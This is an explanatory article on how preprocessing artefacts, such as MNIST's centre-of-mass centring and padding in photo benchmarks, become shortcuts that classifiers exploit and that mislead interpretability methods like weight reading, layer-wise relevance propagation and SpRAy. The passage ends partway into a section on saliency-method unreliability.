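# Centred digits and other preprocessing artefacts as shortcuts that mislead interpretation

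## Shortcuts, preprocessing and the reading of a neural network

MNIST is a benchmark of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, that researchers have long used to test image-recognition programs. In 2020 *Sparsity and interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, laid out the full computation of a small neural network that sorts these digits. A reader who looked up how the network recognises a 7 found that its weights counted ink in the top few rows of the image against a 7. This is odd, since a person can write a 7 anywhere on a page, including against the top edge.

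The benchmark's makers moved every digit so that the average position of its ink fell at the centre of the frame. Much of the ink in a 7 is in its top bar, so the move pushes the digit down and leaves blank rows above it.

The network had learned a real regularity, but it came from how the images were prepared, not from handwriting. Most image benchmarks go through some preprocessing, the fixed operations (cropping, scaling, centring, masking, compression) that people apply to data before training a model on it. A network can score very well by exploiting the side effects of these operations, and a person who inspects that network can form a false belief about digits.

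### What a digit network computes

A network receives each pixel as a number, say 0 for blank and 1 for full ink, so an MNIST image is a list of 784 numbers. The network's basic operation is a weighted sum, in which it multiplies each pixel by a weight, a number set during training, and adds up the results. Ink raises the sum where the weight is positive, lowers it where the weight is negative, and has no effect where the weight is zero. Because there is one weight per pixel, anyone can draw the weights as a picture the size of the digit image, with one colour for positive and another for negative. The blank rows above the 7 appeared in such pictures.

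A ReLU (rectified linear unit) takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A multilayer perceptron stacks layers of such units. Every unit in the first layer receives all the pixels, every unit in the next receives all the outputs of the first, and the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. The network in the LessWrong post had two hidden layers of 32 units between the pixels and the ten logits, which makes 784 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 26,432 weights. Before pruning, it classified more than 95% of the test digits correctly.

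In such a network, a stroke moved two rows down lands on different pixels with different weights, so to the first layer it is a new input. A convolutional layer instead slides one small grid of weights, perhaps 3 by 3, across the whole image and computes the same weighted sum at every place, so a stroke produces the same response wherever it lies. For this reason, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) remarked in a footnote to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a convolutional network could not, by design, learn to classify by location. Their weaker claim elsewhere in the article, that convolution makes this harder, has held up better.

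### Cues that come from the processing

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut, roughly, as a decision rule that works on the benchmark but fails when conditions change in ways that leave the intended task the same. In their simplest example, they trained a three-layer network without convolution to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. The network used location, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance once location no longer predicted the category.

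Location here was a positional cue, meaning that where an object or its ink lay in the frame carried information about its class. The experimenters had added this cue by hand, but with centred digits it can result from the centring calculation itself. For example, suppose a 7 is drawn as a bar ten pixels wide with a stem one pixel wide running down the 19 rows below it, and a 1 is a plain stroke 20 rows high. The average position of the ink is halfway down the 1, but only about six and a half rows below the bar of the 7, because the bar contains about a third of the ink. When both are centred by their ink in a frame 28 rows high, the 1 has four blank rows above it and four below, while the 7 has seven above and one below. Bounding-box centring instead puts the middle of the smallest rectangle enclosing the digit at the middle of the frame. Both digits then have four blank rows above and four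 below, so counting blank rows no longer separates them.

The extra space above the 7 is a preprocessing artefact, meaning a regularity in the data that preprocessing creates and that would vanish or change under another procedure. It still reflects the digit's shape, because a 7 is top-heavy and centring it by ink shifts it down.

This makes such artefacts a little awkward to classify. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, sorts misleading correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds appear more often against water. Others arise when the data are collected, as when only the photographs of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. A centring cue is more like the signature, but the survey traces correlations of that sort to selection bias, and centring involves no selection, since the differences between classes arise even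 though every digit is processed by the same rule.

A recent formal definition also fits these examples poorly. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about predicting how well an algorithm will do on a problem, divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks; in deployment it carries none. Taken literally, this definition excludes the stars and moons, because shape already determines the answer and location adds no information. It also excludes centred digits, because a digit's full outline determines where centring will put it. The looser definition, based on performance on a benchmark and under changed conditions, suits these cases better.

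A good test score doesn't reveal whether a network relies on a shortcut. Practitioners usually split one collection of images at random into a training set, from which the network learns its weights, and a test set, which they hold back to score it. This exposes a network that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a preprocessing artefact, because the same program centred the images in both sets. If blank rows go with 7s in the training set, they go with 7s about as often in the test set.

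Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, produced this effect on purpose with JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves faint traces in the pixels. They randomly assigned one of 22 compression settings to each class of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Then they recompressed every training image, using the setting of its class with some probability and a random setting otherwise, and trained a separate network for each of several probabilities. As the probability rose, so did accuracy on test images recompressed by the same rule. Accuracy on the original test images held steady at low probabilities and dropped at high ones. Someone who saw only the results on recompressed images would have concluded that the networks were getting better at recognising objects.

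A watermark experiment in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the gap more clearly. The experiment put a translucent mark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. Networks trained on these pictures relied on the watermark and got the highest score in the experiment, 0.92 on test pictures with the same imbalance, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Their score fell to 0.79 on test pictures with marks spread evenly over cats and dogs. Networks trained on evenly spread marks scored 0.89 on test pictures of that kind.

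Ordinary training does little to discourage a network from relying on shortcuts. The network receives images and labels, but no description of what makes a 7 a 7. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that training tends to favour whichever rule is easier to learn or less noisy.

Experimenters can reveal a positional cue in two main ways. In a shift test, they move the objects in the test images and leave the trained model unchanged, much as in the stars and moons example. In a retraining test, they change the preprocessing or add augmentation (training on randomly shifted, rotated or otherwise altered copies of the images), train again, and compare the old and new models' accuracy and learned features.

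A shift test shows whether a particular trained network depends on position, while retraining helps identify where the cue came from. A multilayer perceptron that fails a shift test may not have used position to tell the classes apart. It may instead match whole digit shapes, but only where the training digits lay, so it also fails on shifted digits. If a new network trained on digits centred by bounding box no longer treats ink in the top rows as evidence against a 7, that suggests the cue came from centring by ink. If accuracy also holds up, the task can be solved without that cue. This requires another training run and leaves some doubt about the original network, since the new one may have learned a different rule where several would work.

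### Two ways of looking inside

Attribution methods produce heatmaps, images that give each input pixel a score for its contribution to one prediction. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) counts these methods among the most widely used tools for explaining a model's output. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what the network recognised there, as Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. In their example, the head of a woodpecker lights up in a photograph. The network may have relied on the colour of the red stripe, its shape, or the relative position of the body parts, and the viewer has to guess which. Positional cues are hard to recognise for the same reason. If the foot of a 7 lights up, a viewer sees a stroke and cannot tell from the map that it mattered because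 it lay close to the bottom edge. The highlighted locations may also be unreliable, since Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps lit up the watermark almost regardless of whether it had carried any information about the class in training.

Weight reading means interpreting a network from its learned parameters, without relying on particular inputs. This is straightforward for a digit network with no hidden layer, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), because each class has pixels that support it and pixels that inhibit it. When the same team added one hidden layer, they found the units inscrutable. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) instead used layers that multiply two weighted sums together and have no ReLU. The weights of these layers can be broken down exactly into patterns, many of which look like digits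 or pieces of digits. Nobody has to choose a set of images for the inspection, a choice that can make an interpretation look better than it is. However, the weights still depend on the training images and how they were preprocessed. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) reported large weights near the edge of the frame, where MNIST pixels are rarely on, and suspected that the network had overfitted to a few unusual digits. Training with added noise removed these large weights.

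### Three errors of interpretation

If someone has established, by either method, that ink near the top of the image counts against a 7, the most direct mistake is to conclude that 7s have empty space above them. This mistakes a regularity of the dataset for a property of the class. The belief about digits is false even though the description of the network may be accurate. One can check the belief without the network by averaging all the 7s in the dataset, centring them by bounding box, averaging again, and seeing whether the blank band gets narrower.

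Crediting a network with a human concept it does not use is a mistake about the network itself. People are tempted to label a unit that responds to 7s a detector of top bars, because a person would look for a top bar. Geirhos and colleagues call the unspoken step from humanlike performance to a humanlike method the "same strategy assumption". In their example, rats seemed to distinguish colours in a maze despite their poor colour vision, until the experimenters worked out that the animals were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result, adapting the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's 1903 warning against explaining animal behaviour by higher faculties where lower ones would do. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the high-level ability, but it doesn't show that the network lacks it. A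 network could well use both the bar and the blank rows, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that networks can acquire high-level abilities.

Anthropic's informal notes on digit networks give some reason for caution. The team found features that were templates for whole digits, with several per digit for the different ways of drawing it. They had considered that the features might instead represent parts of digits, such as edges, lines or loops. They weren't sure that even the templates were more than clusters of similar images.

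An interpretation can also be right about both the digits and the network but too general. As long as the digits are centred by their ink, a unit may respond only to 7s. Calling it a 7 detector without qualification treats this selectivity as general when it holds only under that preprocessing.

The closest parallel is a study of the language model BERT, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given unit. For one unit, the top sentences among questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same unit were about dated historical events, and in novels they were different again, although the model was unchanged. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences they examined for 25 units, against 14% of sets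 drawn at random. Each unit showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish global concepts, which hold throughout the model's internal space, from dataset-level concepts, which hold only in the region where the sentences of one collection lie. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) partly attributes the problem to looking only at the strongest activations, which it considers unreliable.

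Bolukbasi and colleagues propose confirming an interpretation on several datasets. To reveal preprocessing artefacts, those datasets must differ in how they were processed. Theirs differed in where the sentences came from, but digits collected in five countries would all support the same reading of the blank rows if the same program had centred them all. For a network that has already been trained, the quickest way to create a dataset with different processing is to move the digits.

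## How handwritten digits came to be centred, 1989 to 2012

Before MNIST existed, engineers were already moving digits within their frames to make recognition easier. In the late 1980s, a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories was building a system to read zip codes from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The digits varied in size, slant and pen width. In *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (1989), Denker, Gardner and colleagues describe a preprocessor they built to remove these "meaningless variations" before classification.

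Their program first erased stray marks. It then scaled each digit, keeping its proportions, until it filled either the height or the width of a rectangle 20 pixels wide and 32 high, and centred it there. This is in effect bounding-box centring, because only the outermost ink determines the digit's position. The stray marks had to be erased first because the program would have treated a speck beside the digit as part of it and made the digit smaller to fit both.

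In the same step the program deslanted the digit (some papers call this deskewing). It measured how far the ink drifted sideways from row to row, then shifted the rows to cancel the drift, a method from a 1970 paper by R. G. Casey. Afterwards it thinned every stroke to a skeleton, since pen width doesn't affect which digit someone wrote.

Denker and colleagues intended their system to use a digit's position in the frame. It searched the cleaned-up digit for small patterns, such as the ends of strokes, and recorded where each one lay on a coarse grid of 3 by 5 cells. They reasoned that the classifier needs the approximate location of a feature, such as a stroke ending in the upper left corner, but not its precise location. Scaling and centring made these locations comparable from one digit to the next. A network that uses position may therefore be doing something its designers would have accepted.

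Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, replaced most of these hand-designed steps with a convolutional network that learned its own patterns from the image. They kept the scaling because the network had a fixed number of inputs and the digits, typically about 40 by 60 pixels, varied in size. Their program fitted each digit into 16 by 16 pixels and placed it in a 28 by 28 plane, with a blank margin to keep the network's sliding grids of weights from extending past the edge.

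Nearly a decade later, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) made a fuller case for centring in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. A multilayer perceptron could learn to recognise a shape that has moved, but they expected it to need several units with similar weights, one for each place the shape might appear, and a very large number of training examples. Centring removes most of this need. They warned that it is never perfect, partly because people often normalise handwriting a whole word at a time, which leaves individual characters varying in size, slant and position.

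They used a 7 to explain why a convolutional network suits the task better. Someone can identify a 7 from the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right, and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. Only the approximate relative positions of these parts matter. Their exact positions are irrelevant and "potentially harmful", because they are likely to vary between 7s. This is a fair description of 7s as people write them, but in the paper's dataset, the height at which a 7 sits in its frame depends on its shape.

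### From a scan to a 28 by 28 image

The digits in MNIST came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had collected them from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The scans were black-and-white images of 128 by 128 pixels. NIST had issued the employees' digits for training and the students' digits for testing. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 comparison by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, reports that many entrants in a NIST competition had error rates below 1% on digits held back from the training data but did much worse on the students' digits. The Bell Laboratories group therefore mixed the two sources and called the result modified NIST, or MNIST.

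*The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, the web page by LeCun, Cortes and Burges that distributed the dataset, describes how a program processed the images. The program scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels while preserving its aspect ratio, so a narrow 1 stays narrow. The scaling introduced shades of grey through anti-aliasing, which gives a pixel an intermediate value when it covers both inked and blank pixels of the scan. The program then moved the digit so that its centre of mass, the average position of its ink, fell at the centre of a 28 by 28 pixel frame.

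The centring step could easily have been different. According to a note at the foot of the page, Burges and Cortes first selected and experimented with the digits using bounding boxes. LeCun's version, the one on the page, centres them by centre of mass in a larger window. This method needs the extra room because a digit 20 rows tall exactly fills a 20-row box and can't move, whereas in a 28-row frame it can sit up to four rows above or below the middle.

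By 2019 the exact program had been lost, and Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, tried to reconstruct it from the images. The published description didn't specify how the program cropped the scans, dealt with specks, or rounded the centre of mass to whole pixels. They started with that description and an unusual scaling routine that survived in an old codebase, and generated their own versions of the digits. Many handwritten digits look alike, so they had to compare the faint greys at the edges of strokes to match each MNIST image to its scan. They found a few matches by hand, such as the lightest zero in each set, and used these to correct their program, which made further matches easier to find.

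In the final version, 59,853 of the 60,000 training digits line up with the originals without any shift, and the other 147 are off by one pixel. Their centres of mass lie so close to a pixel boundary that a tiny difference makes the program move the whole digit one pixel more or less. After alignment, no pixel in any of the 60,000 images differs from the original by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

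Yadav and Bottou also found flaws in the original processing, including a slight defect in the scaling code that left a faint periodic pattern in the dark parts of thick strokes. The pattern's period depends on the size of the input image, so some MNIST digits carry a trace of their original size, which scaling was supposed to remove. Yadav and Bottou list this under trivia, and it may be trivial.

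The other flaw is a rounding error that leaves the average centre of mass of the MNIST digits half a pixel from the true centre of the frame. Training on correctly centred images gives substantially worse results on the standard test set. Since the program moves digits by whole pixels, correct rounding would move roughly half of them by one pixel along each axis and leave the rest in place. The error affects every class alike, so it can't by itself help distinguish a 7 from a 1. But since such a small change worsens the results, what the classifiers learned must depend quite closely on particular positions in the frame.

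### What a digit's height in the frame reveals

The effect of centre-of-mass centring is easy to calculate. Number the rows of the frame from 0 at the top to 27 at the bottom, so that the middle of the frame is at 13.5. Number the rows of the digit's own bounding box from 0 as well, and let m be the average row of its ink. To bring that average to the middle of the frame, the program has to put the digit's top edge at row

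t = 13.5 − m.

A digit that is h rows tall then ends at row t + h − 1. (The half-pixel error changes t by the same amount for every digit, so it can be left aside.)

Take a 7 made of a bar 12 pixels wide and 2 rows deep, above a stem 2 pixels wide and 18 rows long. The bar contains 24 pixels with an average row of 0.5, and the stem contains 36 pixels with an average row of 10.5. This gives

m = (24 × 0.5 + 36 × 10.5) / 60 = 6.5,

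so the top edge lands at row 7 and the digit fills rows 7 to 26. A plain 1, 2 pixels wide and 20 rows tall, has m = 9.5 and fills rows 4 to 23.

If these were the only two shapes in the dataset, ink anywhere in rows 24 to 26 would rule out the 1. A classifier could separate them perfectly with one weight on one pixel at the foot of the 7's stem, without using the bar.

Bounding-box centring instead puts the top edge at t = (28 − h)/2, which does not depend on the average row of the ink. Both digits therefore fill rows 4 to 23, which removes the cue.

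Subtracting one formula from the other shows that centre-of-mass centring places a digit (h − 1)/2 − m rows lower than bounding-box centring does. This is the distance between the middle row of the digit's box and the average row of its ink. For the 7 it is 9.5 − 6.5 = 3 rows. The height of an MNIST digit in its frame therefore measures how top-heavy the digit is. A shape whose ink is balanced about its middle row stays centred in the frame. Turning a shape upside down reverses the shift, so the same 7 inverted would fill rows 1 to 20, and a 9 should tend to sit lower than a 6.

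The earlier scaling step is part of the cause. In unscaled handwriting, a long 1 could reach as far down as a 7. Fitting every digit into a 20 by 20 box gives nearly all tall digits the same height, so the row where their ink ends depends only on m.

The cue is less clear in real handwriting. A 7 with a bar only 6 pixels wide has m = 8, so its top edge should be at row 5.5 and its foot reaches row 24 or 25, depending on the rounding. A large flag at the top of a 1 also shifts the digit down, while a horizontal base shifts it up. We can't tell from this arithmetic how well the cue separates the digits that people actually wrote, but the network in the 2020 LessWrong post does rely on it.

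Bounding-box centring leaves other positional information in place. Suppose the stem of the 7 hangs from the right-hand end of its bar. Centring by bounding box puts the stem in columns 18 and 19, and the 1 in columns 13 and 14. A network could still tell the two digits apart by looking for ink in column 18, though not by looking for ink in row 25.

*EMNIST* (2017), a later dataset of letters and digits made from NIST's scans, contains some of the same handwriting processed differently. It scales each character to fill as much of the frame as possible, leaving a border of two blank pixels. A digit that nearly fills its frame has little room to sit high or low, so the blank rows above a 7 should mostly disappear, even though the images were meant to match the characteristics of the MNIST digits.

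### Early results with differently prepared digits

Researchers in the 1990s retrained classifiers on digits prepared in other ways, usually to lower the error rate. For example, LeCun and colleagues state on the MNIST web page that some methods make fewer errors when the digits are centred by bounding box, particularly "template-based" ones such as nearest neighbours and support vector machines. They give no figures, and they ask anyone who recentres the digits to report it.

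A nearest-neighbour classifier compares a new image pixel by pixel with the stored training images and gives it the class of the most similar ones. A support vector machine compares the new image with a selected subset of the training images and combines the results. Both did better on digits without the blank-row cue, so neither method needed that cue to classify them.

The reason for the improvement is less clear, and LeCun and colleagues do not give one. It may be that centre-of-mass centring puts digits of the same class at different heights, which spoils a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The 7 with the 12-pixel bar does sit a row and a half lower than the 7 with the 6-pixel bar, and bounding-box centring would line them up vertically. But it would also put their stems three columns apart, compared with one and a half under centre-of-mass centring. Real digits evidently behave differently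 from these drawings.

There are figures for deslanting. In the 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues trained several classifiers on the regular images and again on a deslanted version, in which the program had sheared each digit until its main axis was vertical and cropped the image to 20 by 20 pixels. These were the error rates on the 10,000 test digits:

| Classifier | Regular images, 28 by 28 | Deslanted images, 20 by 20 |
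|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (no hidden layer) | 12.0% | 8.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Perceptron with 300 hidden units | 4.7% | 1.6% |

For the perceptron, this means about 160 wrong answers instead of 470. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to 1,000 reduced the error on regular images only from 4.7% to 4.5%, so how the digits were prepared mattered far more than the size of the network.

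The two versions differ in frame size as well as slant. The regular images have 784 pixels and the deslanted ones 400, so the linear classifier had 7,850 adjustable parameters on the former and 4,010 on the latter. The smaller frame removes the vertical cue for the 7, because a digit 20 rows tall has no spare rows above or below it. Deslanting alone would leave the cue in place, since it slides rows of ink sideways without changing the amount of ink in each row, and therefore doesn't change m. The improvement could have come from the straightened strokes, the tighter frame or the smaller number of weights, and the table doesn't show which. It does show that these classifiers could do much better without the margin than they had done with it.

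Differences in preprocessing could also distort comparisons between kinds of network. In the 1995 paper, LeCun and colleagues gave deslanted 20 by 20 images to the linear classifier, the nearest-neighbour classifier and the perceptron, but gave their convolutional network, LeNet-4, digits centred by mass and not deslanted. The perceptron's error rate was 1.6% and LeNet-4's was 1.1%. The 1998 paper reports results for both on the regular images. LeNet-4's error rate was still 1.1%, but the 300-unit perceptron's was 4.7%, so the perceptron's preprocessing had hidden most of LeNet-4's advantage.

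Augmentation narrowed the gap much less. LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 randomly shifted, scaled, squeezed and sheared copies to the 60,000 training digits and left the test digits unchanged. The error of LeNet-5, a larger convolutional network, fell from 0.95% to 0.8%, and the 300-unit perceptron's fell from 4.7% to 3.6%. Vertical shifts change the row where a 7 ends, so they might have reduced the perceptron's accuracy if it had depended heavily on that row. Its accuracy improved, but the copies also trained it on other kinds of variation, and those gains could have hidden a loss.

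Support vector machines also improved when they were built to handle known invariances, meaning changes to an image that should not change the answer. In *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, Burges and Schölkopf (1996) used this approach to reduce the error on 10,000 NIST test digits from 1.4% to 1.0%. The MNIST page also lists a 2002 support vector machine by DeCoste and Schölkopf, trained with digits jittered by one pixel. Its error was 0.68% with or without deslanting, although deslanting had cut the errors of the 1998 perceptron by two thirds.

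That list gives two results for nearest neighbours with the same distance measure and no preprocessing, 5.0% from the 1998 paper and 3.09% from Kenneth Wilder of the University of Chicago. If unstated details of the set-up can account for nearly two percentage points, a difference between two groups' results is weak evidence about preprocessing. The pairs of results from a single group are more informative.

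The lowest error rates on the page come from committees, groups of networks that combine their answers. A committee gains most when its members make different mistakes, which can be encouraged by preparing the digits differently for different members. Meier and colleagues did this in 2011 with width normalisation, which stretches or squeezes digits to a chosen width, discarding the natural proportions that the MNIST procedure had preserved. Their committee of 25 perceptrons, each with 800 hidden units, made 0.39% errors. A single perceptron with the same layers, from a 2003 paper by Simard and colleagues, had made 0.7%. Both used elastic distortions, which warp the training images, but the committee also used deslanting and many more networks, so it is unclear how much width normalisation contributed. In 2012 a committee of 35 convolutional networks, also with width normalisation, made 0.23%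 errors.

Width normalisation doesn't remove the vertical cue either. Stretching a digit sideways multiplies the ink in every row by the same factor, so the ink's average row stays the same. Centring the stretched 7 by its ink therefore still puts the foot in row 26. The networks in a committee could train on digits of many widths and still all use the same rows to tell a 7 from a 1.

Methods that scored similarly on MNIST could differ widely on other digits. In 2009 Kermorvant, Bianne and colleagues, in *From isolated handwritten characters to fields recognition*, trained three kinds of classifier on MNIST and then on 60,000 digits from Italian tax forms. The error rose from 0.88% to 2.27% for the convolutional network, from 1.43% to 9.67% for the support vector machine, and from 0.86% to 11.57% for a nearest-neighbour method that allowed for small distortions. The nearest-neighbour method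 thus went from best of the three to worst. Kermorvant and colleagues blame the noise, which included degraded form lines and poor scans. Their program had also cut each field into 16 equal parts, so the digits presumably sat less regularly in their frames than MNIST digits do. Position may therefore have contributed to the errors, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

These results are good evidence that accuracy on handwritten digits depended on how people had prepared the images, sometimes more than on the choice of network. They do not show which features any of the classifiers used, because a perceptron that finds the bar of a 7 could have the same error rate as one that checks for ink in row 25.

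Few users of MNIST had much reason to think about how it was prepared. Deng (2012), in *Best of the Web*, a column in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, recommended the dataset for "saving unnecessary efforts on data preprocessing and formatting". Deng mentioned the centring by mass but described the pixels as binary, although scaling had turned them grey. Even the dataset's own web page seems to be wrong about the order of the test digits. It describes the first 5,000 as the cleaner ones, taken from NIST's original training set, but Yadav and Bottou traced the digits back to their writers and found that the high-school students' digits came first instead.

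## Heatmaps expose hidden cues and shortcut learning gets its name, 2016 to 2020

Researchers can easily draw the weights of a small digit network as a picture, but this doesn't help with a large classifier of photographs. Heatmaps gave them another way to check what such a classifier relied on. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced an influential method for computing heatmaps. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the score that a network gives to a class among the image's pixels. Others later applied it to brain scans.

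### Dividing a score among the pixels

In a model with no hidden layer, each pixel adds its value times its weight to the score, so the division is obvious. Layer-wise relevance propagation extends this to deeper networks by working backwards from the output. Each unit receives a share of the score, called its relevance, and passes it down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit i has the value x_i and feeds unit j through the weight w_ij, its contribution is z_ij = x_i × w_ij, and its relevance is

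R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j.

The fractions that divide a unit's relevance sum to 1, so the total relevance stays the same throughout the backward pass. Under this conservation rule, the pixel scores sum to the network's output.

For example, take two pixels with the values 1 and 0.5, and two hidden ReLU units without added constants. Unit A has the weights 3 and 2, so its value is 3 + 1 = 4. Unit B has the weights 1 and 2, so its value is 1 + 1 = 2. The output is A plus twice B, or 4 + 4 = 8.

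On the way back, A and B each receive a relevance of 4, because each contributed 4 to the output. A passes 3 to the first pixel and 1 to the second. B passes 2 to each. The first pixel ends up with 5 and the second with 3, which add up to 8.

Real networks also have negative contributions. When these nearly cancel the positive ones, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the scores become enormous. A common remedy is to push the divisor away from zero by a fixed amount, but some relevance is then lost. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used a large amount for one of its classifiers because that produced the best heatmaps, even though it broke the conservation rule. The paper judged a heatmap by scrambling the regions it scored highest and measuring how quickly the classifier's output fell. A heatmap can therefore satisfy conservation without being a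 good guide to what matters.

A pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing, whatever its weight, so the basic formula gives it a relevance of 0. If blank paper has the value 0, the empty rows above a 7 stay dark in the heatmap even when ink there would lower the network's score for a 7. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, had the same problem with the black backgrounds of Atari games. For the lowest layer, they switched to a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values.

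### The tag on the horse photographs

The method became well known through a case involving PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. On this benchmark, Bach, Montavon and colleagues compared a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics about small image patches to a linear classifier.

The convolutional network was usually much better than the Fisher vector classifier. On sheep, its average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones) was 74%, against 50% for the Fisher vector classifier. On horses, the scores were close, at 81.6% against 80.5%, which suggested that both had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

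The convolutional network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset, which came from a single online collection. The tags were in both the training and the test images, so a classifier could score better on the test by using them. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

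The heatmap only suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag in the corner, so the researchers tested this by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the convolutional network's output hardly changed. When they put a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse, but it reported one after they pasted the tag into the corner. Across the test set, it also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones. Other differences between the photographs could explain that gap, but in the edited pictures, adding or removing the tag changed nothing else.

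The classifier's design probably made the cue easier to use. It computes separate statistics for the whole image, for three strips and for four quadrants, so it can weight the same pattern differently in different parts of the frame. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that this also encouraged the classifier to rely on position in other ways. It recognised boats largely by water at the bottom of the picture and aeroplanes by plain sky at the top. For a picture of a shipwreck on land, it produced strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane".

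Lapuschkin and colleagues called such classifiers Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and failed when he couldn't see them. The name is still used, and *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a later review, applies it to medical imaging and language models as well.

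### Sorting heatmaps to search a whole dataset

The copyright tag came with the photographs, so it isn't a preprocessing artefact. Lapuschkin and colleagues did find one in the convolutional network, which had seemed to classify images much more sensibly. They used their spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) procedure, which saves people from examining thousands of heatmaps one at a time.

SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image of a class and shrinks each one, in this study to a 20 by 20 grid. It then links each heatmap to the few most similar to it. If the heatmaps form separate groups with hardly any links between them, the classifier is probably using different evidence for different groups of images.

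The procedure counts the groups using a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where W records which heatmaps are linked and D records how many links each one has. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely unconnected groups. Real data usually has a few stray links between groups, so the researchers looked for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. A person then has to look at the groups and decide whether the evidence in each is legitimate.

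SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses. In one, the heat lay on horses and riders, and in another on the hurdles of show-jumping courses. The other two showed the tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape ones. Sorting the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, which covers very few pixels. The two tag groups suggest that SpRAy, because it compares where the heat lies, should be better at finding a cue that stays in one place than one that moves around.

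In a small group of the convolutional network's heatmaps for aeroplanes, the heat unexpectedly lay along the top and bottom edges of the image. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the missing space by repeating the pixels at the border. When the photograph shows an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces smooth blue bands above and below it. The network had learned to treat these bands as evidence of an aeroplane.

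To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the images square in other ways, without retraining the network. They mirrored the picture at its edges, cropped it, or filled the space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score for aeroplane photographs. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour. On photographs of other things, sky-blue bands raised the aeroplane score, and bands of uniform colour had more effect at the top and bottom than at the sides.

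Noise at the border could lower a network's score simply because the training images contained nothing like it. That doesn't explain as easily why sky-blue bands raise the aeroplane score for images of other objects, so the evidence that the network used the border as a cue is fairly good. It is less clear how much the network needed the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network did not mainly depend on the border, but they did not train a new network with different padding to see whether it would do as well.

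Both the bands and the blank rows above a 7 came from rules applied in the same way to every class. Both also carry some real information, which for the bands is about the sky around the object.

This finding also weakens the 2015 conclusion by Bach and colleagues that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. They had divided the average relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it, and aeroplanes were among the classes where the convolutional network appeared to use context least. The padding cue was in the same network, but an average over a class can easily hide a cue that matters for only some of its images. The researchers had also missed the cue when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

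### A different heatmap for the same network

Preprocessing can also make a heatmap misleading when the network has learned nothing from the preprocessing. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a common preprocessing step, adding a constant to every input.

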